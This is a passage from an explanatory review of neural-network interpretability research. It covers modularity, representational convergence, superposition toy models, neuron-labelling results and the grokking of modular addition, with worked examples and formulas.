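where XOR is true if exactly one of its two inputs is true. A circuit with a separate module for each XOR can switch between these functions by changing its last gate, but a tangled circuit may need rebuilding. In his doctoral thesis, Kashtan reports that constant goals typically led to highly optimal systems without modules, so performance alone did not require them. Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues (2009), in *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure*, studied the effect in a model simple enough to solve mathematically, and noted that goals which vary in this way can also make evolution dramatically faster.

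It is unclear which case language models resemble. Their objective is always to predict the next token, but different texts combine the same sub-problems, such as grammar, arithmetic and remembering names, in different ways. However, each training step averages over a large mixture of texts, so the network never spends the equivalent of 20 generations on one combination.

Daniel Filan, who doubted Olah's curve, looked for modules directly. Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, treated a network as a graph, with a link between two neurons as strong as the absolute value of the weight between them. (In convolutional networks, they used whole detectors in place of neurons.) An algorithm then divided the neurons into 12 clusters X₁ to X₁₂, trying to minimise

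n-cut = Σ W(Xᵢ, rest of network) / vol(Xᵢ)

Here W is the total strength of the links that leave a cluster, and vol is the total strength of all the links attached to its neurons. If all those links have a total strength of 100, and the ones that leave the cluster have a total strength of 70, the cluster adds 0.7 to the n-cut. Dividing the n-cut by 12, the number of clusters, gives the average share of link strength that leaves a cluster. Even random weights form clusters to some extent, so the researchers also shuffled the weights within each layer and repeated the clustering, 50 times for most networks and 100 times for the ImageNet ones.

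| Network | n-cut | Average n-cut after shuffling |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, handwritten digits | 10.024 | 10.165 |
| Same, with 90 percent of weights pruned | 8.880 | 9.183 |
| Same, pruned and trained with dropout | 8.350 | 9.247 |
| Small convolutional network, digits, pruned | 10.462 | 10.034 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 7.800 | 8.213 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 4.125 | 4.185 |
| Inception-V3, ImageNet | 2.906 | 2.938 |

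In each of the three fully connected conditions, all five trained networks were more clustered than any of their shuffled versions. Each of the six ImageNet networks was more clustered than at least 99 of its 100 shuffled versions. Filan and colleagues conclude that clusterability is common, which gives some hope that networks are modular. However, the effects are small. Even in the pruned digit network with dropout, 70 percent of the link strength leaves the average cluster, against 77 percent after shuffling. For ResNet-50, the figures are 34.4 and 34.9 percent. The small convolutional network was less clustered than its shuffled versions. A VGG network trained on small photographs without dropout was much less clustered than its shuffled versions (8.189 against 3.819, where higher means less clustered).

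In a further experiment, each image showed two digits side by side, and the network had to give the last digit of their sum. This task has two separate sub-problems, and the pruned networks were clearly clustered, at 8.460 against 9.181. In another, both halves showed the same digit and the network only had to name it. The figures were then closer, at 8.923 against 9.036. These results fit Kashtan and Alon's idea that modules reflect sub-problems.

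In the other experiment, networks memorised random labels for 3,000 images of random noise. Without dropout they scored 8.746 against 9.154, so they were about as clustered as networks trained on real digits. Noise contains no concepts to learn, so a network can have measurable clusters with no meaning to people. A researcher still has to find out what each cluster does.

### Whether strong models converge

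If the world or the training process favours certain representations, separately trained networks should come to resemble each other. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that networks with different data and objectives are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's cave, with photographs and sentences as the shadows of one underlying world.

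They measure alignment by comparing neighbours. Give the same n inputs to models A and B and, for each input i, find the k inputs whose representations are closest to it in each model. Call these sets N_A(i) and N_B(i). The alignment is the average over all inputs of

|N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k

Suppose k is 3 and the input is a photograph of a terrier. If one model's nearest photographs show a spaniel, a wolf and a fox, and the other's show a spaniel, a wolf and a cat, the score for this input is 2/3. To compare a vision model with a language model, the researchers gave the vision model images from Wikipedia and the language model their captions.

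Among 78 vision models, those that did well on more tasks had more similar representations, while weak models' representations varied more. Language models that were better at predicting text also aligned more closely with vision models, even ones trained only on images. But the highest alignment score was only about 0.16 out of 1. If the score compared each input's 10 nearest neighbours in the two models, that would mean fewer than two in common on average. This is well above chance, which would be about 0.01 with 1,000 inputs. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the score indicates strong alignment with some noise or poor alignment with major differences left to explain.

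"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" (2024) gives three reasons to expect different networks to develop similar representations. First, training on more tasks leaves fewer possible representations, because a representation has to work well for all of them. Second, if a best representation exists, larger networks are more likely to find it. Third, deep networks tend to find simple solutions, and this tendency strengthens as they grow, which should keep large networks from using their extra capacity on needlessly complicated representations. The second argument assumes that there is a single best representation, or at least that the good ones resemble each other. The third assumes that the same solutions are simple for different networks.

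Huh and colleagues also work out an idealised case mathematically. They consider learners that judge whether two observations, a and b, occurred close together. The best representation f for this task satisfies

f(a) · f(b) = log [ P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b)) ] + constant

If a and b each occur 1 percent of the time and occur together 0.5 percent of the time, the ratio of their joint probability to the product of their separate probabilities is 50, and its natural logarithm is 3.9. If every event in the world produced exactly one picture and one sentence, these probabilities would be the same for pictures and sentences, so a learner trained on either would arrive at the same numbers. But real captions leave out most of what a picture shows, and no picture conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech". In line with this, more detailed captions gave better alignment.

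### Re-tests of convergence

A similarity score can rise with model size even when two models have nothing in common. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) identify two causes in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. The first is width, the number of values in each representation. Centered kernel alignment (CKA), a common measure, compares all the similarities between inputs at once. With 1,000 inputs, a standard version of CKA gives two unrelated sets of random numbers a score of about 0.09 if each representation has 100 values, and about 0.5 if each has 1,000. The second is depth. Researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs of layers to compare and two 48-layer models have 2,304, so the deeper models have many more chances to get a high score by luck.

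To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the inputs of one model, so that images no longer matched their captions, and recalculated the score many times, repeating the search for the best layers each time. They counted only similarity above the level that shuffling produced. After this correction, the convergence that measures like CKA had shown largely disappeared. The models still matched in which inputs were neighbours, including between vision and language, but no longer in local distances. Two models may both place the terrier next to the spaniel, but at different distances. The models therefore have some structure in common, but much less than a shared model of reality.

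*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compares language models with 1.5 to 72 billion weights. Untrained models with random weights had an average similarity, measured by CKA, of 0.864, while trained models had only 0.612. The paper attributes much of the similarity to shared architecture, and suggests that language models converge on how they represent their input but diverge in how they reason with it. Network width inflates CKA, so 0.864 probably overstates the similarity. Shared input may also contribute, because the untrained models receive the same text and similar inputs can stay similar after a random transformation. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) similarly argues that a representation depends on both the model and the data fed into it, so the models and their capacity are unlikely to explain the alignment alone.

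Current models also learn mostly from photographs, text and code that people produced, so they may be converging on the world as people record it rather than on the world itself. Such models would probably pick up many human concepts, which would make their representations easier to read. There would be less reason to expect this of a system that learned mainly from its own experiments. Most of the evidence concerns still images and text, and *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) notes that models that predict the effects of actions remain largely unexplored.

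### Shared by models, known to people

Even perfect convergence would not make networks readable, because every strong model could share a concept that no person has. Two chess programs might both use a pattern that no grandmaster has noticed (researchers have looked for such concepts in AlphaZero), and a player couldn't work out the pattern just from knowing that both programs use it. Several vision models contain "Rosetta neurons", individual units that respond to the same patterns across models, but someone still has to work out what each one detects.

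For colour, the concepts that models share coincide with human ones. Huh and colleagues arranged colours by how often they occur together in images and, separately, using language models. Both arrangements roughly match how people perceive the similarity of colours. Shared and human concepts seem to differ in the vision model DINOv2. Language models that align better with it tend to do better at common-sense reasoning and mathematics, so it apparently has structure in common with strong models. Yet its features were the hardest for people to locate in the study by Colin and colleagues.

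Similarity measures also can't establish what a representation is about. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) calls this the disjunction problem, after a puzzle in philosophy. An internal state might occur when a network is shown a horse and also when it is shown a cow in poor light. The state could represent "horse" and sometimes be wrong, or represent "horse or dimly lit cow" and always be right. Finding the same pattern of activity in a second network doesn't settle the question, because the same two readings are possible there. Researchers would need to know how the rest of the network uses the state, for instance whether the network then predicts a saddle.

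### The same skull, drawn two ways

Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) challenge the assumption that better performance means better representations in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*. They use tiny networks that each draw one image. Each network takes a pixel's horizontal and vertical position and its distance from the centre, and outputs the pixel's colour. Running the network on every pixel produces the whole image. Plotting a neuron's activation at every pixel also produces an image, so researchers can see what that neuron does on every possible input, which no one can do for a language model.

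Some of these networks came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred images. A visitor saw 15 pictures, chose one or more as parents, and got a new generation with small random changes to the networks' weights and connections. The site set no target, and visitors followed whatever looked interesting. One line of descent led to a picture of a skull. Kumar and colleagues converted the skull network into ordinary layers, made a copy with new random weights, and trained the copy by gradient descent to produce effectively the same picture.

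The two networks differed internally. In the bred network, left-right symmetry appears early and persists through the layers, and separate neurons correspond to the outline, eyes, nose and mouth. Changing one weight might widen the mouth or make the skull wink. In the trained copy, the neurons show a patchwork with no clear symmetry until the final output, and changing a weight distorts the skull in meaningless ways. Kumar and colleagues call such a representation fractured, because it splits one concept across separate pieces, and entangled, because things that should be independent affect each other.

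The researchers also tested whether the trained copy has clean features that are spread over several neurons. They tried other directions in the space of activations, and they moved the weights in random directions, a test that does not depend on the choice of features. The bred skull still changed in meaningful ways, and the trained copy still lost its shape. They found the same contrast in two other Picbreeder images, and in trained networks with a standard type of neuron.

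They suspect that how a network reaches its solution affects its internal structure. In the bred network's ancestry, symmetry appeared between the 20th and 36th iterations, long before anything looked like a skull, and later features built on it. Gradient descent trained its network directly on the finished picture. Earlier work found that the evolutionary algorithm also produced bloated networks when it had a Picbreeder image as a fixed target and no people to guide it. This suggests, as Kashtan and Alon's circuits do, that the messy structure may come from fixed goals rather than gradient descent. Another possible explanation is that the people choosing the parents favoured networks whose offspring varied in ways that made sense to them. In that case, Picbreeder was partly selecting for readability.

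The comparison shows that two networks can give the same output for every possible input and still compute it differently. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) points out that two representations can be equivalent in everything an observer sees but respond differently when someone intervenes to change them. This limits what measurements of alignment between models can show, because they compare activations on ordinary inputs without changing anything inside the models.

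The skull experiment is much weaker evidence about large models, because each network learned one picture, whereas Huh and colleagues expect convergence from learning many tasks at once. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that a network trained on enough skull images might learn that skulls are symmetric, and they suggest testing this by training on two images, then four, then eight.

Kumar and colleagues' evidence from language models is mostly about behaviour. GPT-3 correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in all three trials, but each time gave 10 as the total for 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese. They take this as clear evidence that the model has separate mechanisms for adding different objects. It could equally come from a single mechanism that receives a less accurate count of the birds. GPT-4 gets such sums right, and they reply that better coverage might hide the fracture without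 removing it. That is possible, but then correct answers can't count against the hypothesis, and only studies of the models' internals can test it.

Researchers found that a transformer trained on moves in the board game Othello tracked the board with many narrow rules. One rule is roughly that if a player has just moved to A4 while B4 and C4 are occupied, the pieces on B4, C4 and D4 now belong to that player. This representation is fractured, because a person would use one rule for the whole board. But a person can read each rule, so the remaining difficulty is the number of rules.

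## 2022–2025: Superposition as a reason for capable networks to be tangled

According to the superposition hypothesis, a network could learn the clean features that these arguments predict and still have unreadable neurons, because it has more features than neurons. Elhage, Hume and colleagues at Anthropic and Harvard, including Chris Olah, tested this in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). They used networks small enough to inspect every weight, and synthetic data whose true features they knew in advance.

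The hypothesis relies on two facts. First, a space of m dimensions has room for only m directions at right angles to each other, but the number of directions that are nearly at right angles grows exponentially with m. Second, most features are absent most of the time. Few tokens refer to Martin Luther King, for example, so a neuron reserved for him would almost always be inactive. Since two features will rarely appear together, a network can represent many features with directions that overlap slightly.

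### Two features in one dimension

The toy model compresses a list of n features, x, into a shorter list of m numbers, h, and then tries to reconstruct the original:

h = Wx

x' = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Each column of W is the direction that represents one feature. To read a feature back, the model measures how far h points along that feature's direction. It then adds a constant from b, called a bias, and ReLU replaces negative results with zero. In the data, each feature is zero with probability S, its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts W and b to minimise

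L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ (xᵢ − x'ᵢ)²

The importance Iᵢ represents how much a feature would help with a real task. For example, a floppy-ear detector is very important in a network that distinguishes dog breeds.

In the smallest case, two equally important features share one dimension. For simplicity, suppose that each feature is present independently with probability p and has the value 1 when present, and that the biases are zero. If the weights are +1 and −1, then h = x₁ − x₂, and the two reconstructions are ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h).

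| Features present | Probability | h | Reconstruction | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither | (1 − p)² | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| first only | p(1 − p) | 1 | 1, 0 | 0 |
| second only | p(1 − p) | −1 | 0, 1 | 0 |
| both | p² | 0 | 0, 0 | 2 |

With sharing, the model makes a mistake only when both features appear, so its average error is 2p². If it stores only the first feature, it makes an error of 1 whenever the second appears, so its average error is p. Sharing therefore gives a lower average error when p is below 0.5. At p = 0.05, the average error is 0.005 with sharing and 0.05 without it. Using the best possible biases and weight sizes lowers both averages slightly, but sharing still gives the lower error for every p below 0.5.

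This depends on the ReLU. Without it, the model would output −1 for the second feature whenever only the first was present, and the loss from sharing would be 2p, twice the loss from dropping a feature. More generally, a linear model never gains by representing more features than it has dimensions.

The better choice also depends on the second feature's importance, I. If I is below 1, dropping the feature gives a loss of only Ip, while sharing gives a loss of (1 + I)p². Sharing is then better only if p is below I/(1 + I), which is about 0.09 for a feature one tenth as important as the other. As p falls below this threshold, the best weights jump directly from (1, 0) to (1, −1). Elhage and colleagues call such a jump a phase change. They trained ten models at each of many combinations of importance and sparsity, and these models also switched abruptly, much as their calculations predicted.

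### Pentagons and other arrangements

With more features, the overlaps form regular shapes. Elhage and colleagues trained a model to store five features in two dimensions. When the features appeared often, the model gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the rest. When the features were rare, it stored all five, in directions that point to the corners of a pentagon.

If these directions have length 1, neighbouring ones overlap by cos 72°, or 0.31, and the others by cos 144°, or −0.81. When one feature is present with value 1, the model correctly outputs 1 for it but also outputs 0.31 for each of its two neighbours, which should be zero. ReLU sets the negative values for the remaining two to zero. Trained models reduce the false outputs by making the biases slightly negative and the directions a little longer. With a squared length of 1.45 and a bias of −0.45, the output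 for the present feature is still 1 and the neighbours' outputs fall to zero. But weaker features then come out too low, with a value of 0.5 becoming about 0.28.

Elhage and colleagues define the share of a dimension that a feature gets as

Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (Ŵᵢ · Wⱼ)²

where Ŵᵢ is the feature's direction scaled to length 1. For the pentagon, the sum is 1 + 2(0.31²) + 2(0.81²) = 2.5, so each feature gets two fifths of a dimension. In models with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, the shares clustered at a few such fractions. Two features in opposite directions get a half each, three in a triangle get two thirds, and four in a tetrahedron get three quarters. The researchers themselves wrote that this seemed almost "too elegant to be true" and was probably at least partly peculiar to their toy model.

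Real features also tend to occur together. The toy models placed features that appear together at right angles where they could, and features that never appear together in opposite directions. One model stored two groups of ten features in ten dimensions. Directions within each group were nearly perpendicular, so those features hardly interfered with each other. If real networks do this, a researcher who looks only at texts on one subject might find little superposition. When there was too little room, however, the models sometimes merged features that always appear together. If a network stores only "fur and ears", even a better reading method can't recover a separate feature for fur.

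### From directions to neurons

The individual numbers in h have no special role in this version of the model, because rotating all the directions together would leave its behavior unchanged. The same is true of a transformer's residual stream. But each MLP neuron passes through its own nonlinear function, which can make features line up with neurons. Another version of the model, built to study this effect, also applies a ReLU to h, so that its numbers become neurons.

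This version had ten features of decreasing importance and five neurons. When features were present at least half the time, each neuron represented a single feature and the model dropped the others. When they were present between 20 and 50 percent of the time, the three most important features had their own neurons, and three more features shared the remaining two neurons. At 5 to 8 percent, the model stored eight features and all five neurons were polysemantic. Below about 4 percent, the model stored all ten features, each in its own pair of neurons. Five neurons form ten pairs, and each neuron belongs to four of them, so every neuron responded to four features.

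To get these results, the researchers trained 1,000 models at each setting and kept the one with the lowest loss. They also admitted that the task gives the model no use for the ReLU in its hidden layer. In a further experiment, the network had to compute the absolute value of each feature, and it could do so while the features were in superposition. This led them to suggest that real networks noisily simulate much larger ones, in which every feature would have its own neuron.

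If so, a network with tangled neurons still contains clean structure, but researchers have to find the directions before they can read it. They used sparse autoencoders to search for these directions. Superposition therefore casts much less doubt on whether clean structure exists than on whether people can find it.

Superposition also gives a reason to expect a conflict between capability and readable neurons. A network that reserves a neuron for each feature can represent fewer features than a network of the same size whose features share neurons, so it will probably have a higher loss. Training to reduce loss therefore makes a network more capable but also makes its neurons harder to read.

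Olah had hoped that larger networks would need less superposition because they have more neurons. But in the toy models with equally important features, doubling the number of dimensions also doubled the number of features the model learned, as long as there were plenty left to learn, so the number of features per dimension stayed the same. Larger networks would have clearer neurons only if they started to run out of useful features, which seems unlikely for text because it contains a huge number of rare names, phrases and facts.

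The result depends on how many features matter and how often they are present. The toy data has many features, each rarely present. In Wentworth's gas, two quantities matter and both are always present, so packing has no advantage. If most of what a network needs to know is like the gas, superposition should be a minor problem.

Packing features together also makes a network less robust. Because features overlap, an attacker can make many small changes to the input that add up to a false reading of an important feature. The toy models became more than three times as vulnerable to such attacks as superposition formed. Training the models against the attacks reduced superposition, but removed it completely only when the attacks were unreasonably large, about 80 percent the size of the input. Developers who need robust models might therefore also get more readable ones, but those models might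 perform worse. Elhage and colleagues hesitated to claim that superposition explains why real networks are vulnerable.

### Superposition and the gains from scale

Superposition might explain why larger language models predict text better. Apart from a part that no model can remove, their loss falls by a steady proportion each time the model doubles in size, a pattern called a scaling law. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) derives such a law from a modified version of the toy model in which some features are more frequent than others. The paper controls the amount of superposition through weight decay, a training setting that shrinks the weights slightly at every step. Strong decay leaves little superposition, while reversing it, so that training pushes each direction towards length 1, produces a lot.

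With little superposition, the model stores the most frequent features and drops the rest, so its loss is proportional to the total frequency of the dropped features. Suppose the i-th most common feature has a frequency proportional to 1/i^α, with α above 1. In the ideal case, the loss of a model with m dimensions is then proportional to 1/m^(α−1). For α = 1.2, doubling m lowers the loss by 13 percent. If the frequencies follow some other pattern, the loss doesn't follow a power law.

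With strong superposition, the model stores every feature, and the error comes from the overlaps. If only feature j is present, it adds about Wᵢ · Wⱼ to the reading of feature i, which produces a squared error of (Wᵢ · Wⱼ)². The squared components of a vector of length 1 along m perpendicular axes add up to 1, so they average 1/m. Two unrelated directions therefore have a squared overlap of about 1/m. Careful arrangement can't improve on this much. Among ν vectors of length 1, the largest overlap is at least

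κ = √[(ν − m) / (m(ν − 1))]

For 50,000 features, κ² is 0.00098 in 1,000 dimensions and 0.00048 in 2,000. Doubling the width roughly halves the error, almost regardless of how often each feature occurs. But the loss falls faster when frequencies are very uneven, with α above about 1.5, which Liu, Liu and Gore inferred from their experiments and didn't prove. At the same width, the toy models with strong superposition had lower losses than those with little.

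To test the prediction, they examined four families of open language models, OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia, with about 100 million to 70 billion weights. They treated each token in the vocabulary as a feature, and its vector in the table that produces the model's final predictions as the feature's direction. The average squared overlap between these vectors fell roughly as 1/m. They then fitted the models' losses to

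L = C / m^a + L₀

where L₀ is the part of the loss that doesn't depend on the model's size, such as the unpredictability of the text itself. The theory predicts that a is about 1, and the fit gave 0.91 ± 0.04. A published scaling law for the Chinchilla models implies 0.88 ± 0.06. Both are close to 1, although each falls short by about twice its stated margin.

This is decent evidence that width limits how accurately language models represent things, but much weaker evidence about neurons. A table with more than fifty thousand tokens and at most a few thousand dimensions has to contain overlapping vectors, whatever the network does with its neurons. The table also reads from the residual stream, whose individual axes researchers generally don't expect to be meaningful. An exponent near 1 could have other causes too. Liu, Liu and Gore mention an earlier model by Jinyeop Song and colleagues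 in which loss is also inversely proportional to width, because many weights do the same job and their noise averages out. They think this model applies mainly to networks with more weights than necessary. They also left out the losses that arise as the transformer's layers process the text, which they expect to matter more in models above 70 billion weights.

"Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling" recommends that developers encourage superposition so that smaller models can match larger ones. It cites nGPT, a design that fixes the lengths of many vectors at 1 and trains faster, as an example of what might work. Interpretability researchers would usually prefer less superposition. But competition gives developers a reason to follow the advice, and those who do may get cheaper models that are harder to read.

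### What researchers found in language models

Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, looked for superposition directly in the neurons of language models. They used probes, which are simple classifiers that predict from a network's activations whether the input has some property, such as being in French. Each probe could use only k neurons. If one neuron is enough, the network has something like a French neuron, and if the probe needs many, the feature is spread out. They tested more than 100 features in seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and scored each probe with

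F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of the probe's positive answers that are right, and recall is the share of true cases that it finds. A neuron that fires on every mention of a politician and equally often on other things has a recall of 1, a precision of 0.5 and an F1 of 0.67. It might be polysemantic, or it might detect politics in general. The F1 would be 0.67 in either case, so the researchers also looked at what else each neuron responded to.

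In the early layers, Gurnee and colleagues found what the toy models predict. The language models represented "social security" through a combination of neurons, each of which also fired on many unrelated phrases. The first quarter of the MLP layers also tended to have large weights and negative biases, the combination that the toy models use to filter out false readings. In the middle layers, single neurons seemed dedicated to broader properties, such as whether the text is Python code. This fits the theory, because there are far more phrases than neurons and each phrase is rare, whereas there are few programming languages. However, Gurnee and colleagues warn that their methods can't establish conclusively that a neuron is monosemantic.

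Identifying a feature took fewer neurons, on average, in larger models. Some features gained a dedicated neuron as the models grew and others split into finer ones, but many stayed the same or changed without a clear pattern. This modestly supports Olah's view that stronger models are clearer. Part of the improvement may arise because a larger model has more neurons, so one of them is more likely to match any given feature.

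OpenAI's attempt to label every neuron in GPT-2 XL had much worse results. Chan (2024), in *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity*, reports that GPT-4's descriptions captured more than half of the variance in activation (a correlation above about 0.71) for only 5,203 of the 307,200 neurons, or 1.7 percent. Many of even these descriptions are probably faulty, since Huang and colleagues found serious errors among those that scored 0.8 or more.

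OpenAI suggested that scores might have fallen sharply for larger models because later layers are harder to explain, and Atkinson and Feucht report that scores did fall with depth. The poor scores for larger models need not contradict the probing result, because Gurnee and colleagues searched for neurons that matched a chosen concept, while OpenAI searched for a concept that matched a chosen neuron. A larger model may have a better neuron for French and also thousands more neurons for which nobody can find a short description.

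The low scores are partly due to the descriptions. GPT-4 wrote worse descriptions than people did, and scores rose when it had to think of counterexamples and revise its work. In *NeuronScope*, Liu and colleagues split a neuron's behaviour into several components, and across three open models their descriptions correlated better with the activations than single-pass descriptions did. OpenAI also raised scores by training models with different activation functions, so a network's design affects how readable its neurons are. In August 2023, OpenAI discovered that it had run GPT-2 with a slightly different activation function from the original, according to a copy of its notes on Ecosyste.ms. The model behaved very similarly, but the activations GPT-4 had tried to describe differed from the original model's.

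Later work complicates the case against neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, report that MLP neurons provide as sparse a set of features as sparse autoencoders do, and they use neurons to trace circuits. If neurons were arbitrary mixtures of the real features, we would expect a learned dictionary to be clearly sparser. However, a computation that involves few neurons is easy to follow only if people can also tell what each neuron does.

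### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

Chan noticed that many researchers treat polysemanticity and superposition as the same thing, and wrote a post arguing that polysemanticity is an observation and superposition is one explanation of it. If a layer has more features than neurons, some neurons must respond to several features. But a layer with enough neurons for all its features may also have polysemantic neurons, if those features don't line up with individual neurons.

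Suppose that French text gives two neurons activations of 2 and 1, and that text about sport gives them 1 and 2. Both neurons respond to both subjects, so both look polysemantic. Yet there are only two features, and a researcher can recover each of them exactly from the activations a and b:

French = (2a − b) / 3

sport = (2b − a) / 3

Text that is both French and about sport gives activations of 3 and 3, from which the formulas correctly recover 1 and 1, with no interference between the two features.

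Training can produce such arrangements by accident. A network starts with random weights, so two features may start out most strongly connected to the same neuron, and training can then strengthen both connections. A 2024 workshop paper that Chan quotes calls this incidental polysemanticity. If 1,000 features each started out on a random one of 10,000 neurons, about 50 pairs would share a neuron, even though 1,000 neurons would be enough to give each feature its own. In Chan's own small experiments, networks often failed to find a perfect solution with one feature per neuron, although one existed. Wider networks solved the task perfectly, but their neurons were still polysemantic.

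Features might also not be directions. Researchers at the company Conjecture found that scaling the activations of one layer of InceptionV1, which leaves their direction unchanged, altered what later layers represented. A network could also use something like a binary code. Three on-or-off neurons can number eight animals, with each neuron active for four otherwise unrelated animals. Chan thinks that training is unlikely to produce the most extreme codes of this kind, and that the success of probes is good evidence that networks represent a lot of information as directions.

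A reader may also not know the concept that a direction represents. A commenter on Chan's post imagines a researcher who knows too little physics to have learned about entropy and who studies a direction that tracks it. The direction responds both to heat and to two gases mixing, so the researcher concludes that it is polysemantic, even though it represents a single quantity.

Chan admits that he has not demonstrated polysemanticity without superposition in a real model, and he expects superposition to cause a substantial share of the polysemanticity researchers see. He also doubts some details of the toy models. For example, they penalise every small false reading, but real networks can probably learn to ignore these.

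The cause of polysemanticity affects both the remedy and its drawbacks. If features are only misaligned with the neurons, researchers can read them by choosing better axes, and developers could perhaps align them during training without losing any capability. If a layer holds more features than neurons, no choice of axes separates them all, and developers who want one feature per neuron have to drop some features or widen the network. If the layer uses a binary code, researchers would have no feature directions to look for. Chan reports a colleague's warning that current methods couldn't cleanly distinguish such a code from other causes of polysemanticity.

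## 2022–2026: Small networks that were read in full and proved correct

A language model's neurons are hard to interpret, partly because nobody knows in advance what the model computes. Some researchers have therefore studied very small networks trained on tasks with a known right answer, where they can try to work out the whole algorithm from the weights and then check it. In the best cases, they have explained nearly everything a network does or proved a minimum accuracy over all possible inputs. These results are the strongest evidence that people can extract and verify what a network has learned, although the tasks are very simple.

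### Addition on a circle

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) studied modular addition, in which totals wrap round to zero at a fixed number called the modulus, as hours do on a clock. With a modulus of 7, for example, 3 + 6 is 2. Their main network used a modulus of 113 and was a one-layer transformer with four attention heads, 512 MLP neurons and roughly 226,000 weights. It trained on 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers.

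The network soon answered every training question correctly but did badly on pairs it hadn't been trained on. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on those pairs rose to nearly 100 percent. Researchers call this delayed generalisation "grokking".

The finished network turns each number into an angle, so that counting upwards means moving around a circle. For a frequency k, the number a gets the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113. The calculation then has three steps:

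1. The embedding, which is the table of vectors for the input tokens, supplies the sine and cosine of wa and wb.
2. The attention and MLP components combine these into the sine and cosine of the total angle:

   cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

   sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

3. The output weights give each possible answer c the score

   cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

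The score reaches its maximum of 1 only when a + b − c is zero or a multiple of 113, so the right answer always wins. With one frequency it would barely win, because the best wrong answer would score 0.998. The network adds up the scores for five frequencies (k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), whose waves all peak together only at the right answer. The effect is easier to see for 3 + 6 with a modulus of 7:

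| Possible answer c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| k = 2 | −0.90 | −0.22 | 1 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| k = 3 | 0.62 | −0.90 | 1 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.22 |
| Total | −0.5 | −0.5 | 3 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

The first frequency alone gives the right answer a lead of 0.38 over its nearest rivals, and all three together give it a lead of 3.5.

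Nanda and colleagues tested their account with ablations. The account predicts that the output depends on only ten directions in the space of MLP activations, a sine and a cosine for each of the five frequencies.

| Change to the network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00000024 |
| Replace 433 of the 512 neurons with trigonometric formulas | 0.00000025 |
| Keep only the ten directions in the MLP activations | 0.00000012 |
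| Keep only the five frequencies in the output | 0.00000007 |
| Remove the ten directions | 5.27 |

A network that gave all 113 answers the same probability would have a loss of 4.73, so this network does worse than guessing when the ten directions are removed. It does better than the original when only those directions are kept, so the other components seem to contribute mostly noise.

For 433 of the neurons, a formula with a single frequency explains more than 85 percent of the variation in activation. But someone who listed the pairs of numbers that most activate one of these neurons would probably see no pattern. The network became readable when the researchers applied a Fourier transform, which rewrites a list of numbers as a sum of waves. Finding the structure took a concept that mathematicians happened to have already.

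### What happens during the delay

Once Nanda and colleagues knew the algorithm, they could look for it at earlier stages of training. They measured how well the network did with only the five frequencies, and how badly it did on the training questions without them. During the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised the training data without using the frequencies. From then until about pass 9,400, it gradually came to rely on the trigonometric algorithm for the training questions, while its accuracy on the other pairs stayed low. The sudden improvement came afterwards, when weight decay removed the remaining memorised answers.

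A jump in what a network can do may follow thousands of training steps of gradual change inside it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, describes grokking as the setting in which researchers have most completely demonstrated internal measures of this gradual progress. It also reports that a theory of competition between the memorising circuit and the general one correctly predicted "ungrokking", in which a network goes back to memorising.

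This would be useful for anyone who wants a warning before a model gains a dangerous ability. But the researchers built the measures from the finished algorithm, so they knew what to look for, and they could not have predicted when the jump would come. They also acknowledge that the analysis took a lot of manual work on one small network.

### A second algorithm for the same task

Similar networks don't always learn the same method. In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong, Liu and colleagues trained networks to add modulo 59. A standard transformer learned the algorithm above, which they call the Clock. A version whose attention didn't depend on the input also placed the numbers on circles, but it averaged the two points instead of adding their angles.

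This works because the midpoint between a and b always lies on the same line through the centre if a + b is the same. The network can therefore find the answer from the line nearest to the midpoint, much like working out which slice of a pizza a piece of pepperoni is on. The score for c becomes

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The first factor is small when a and b are on nearly opposite sides of the circle, because their midpoint is then close to the centre, where the slices meet. For 3 + 6 with a modulus of 7, the three frequencies contribute 0.22, 0.90 and 0.62 to the right answer, instead of 1 each. The total is 1.75, still far above the best wrong answer's 0.22.

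When Zhong and colleagues reduced this network's embedding to a single circle, the Pizza formula explained about 99 percent of the variance in its outputs, while the Clock formula explained about 75 percent. They also found that networks often run several imperfect copies of the Pizza algorithm in parallel and that some learn more complicated procedures.

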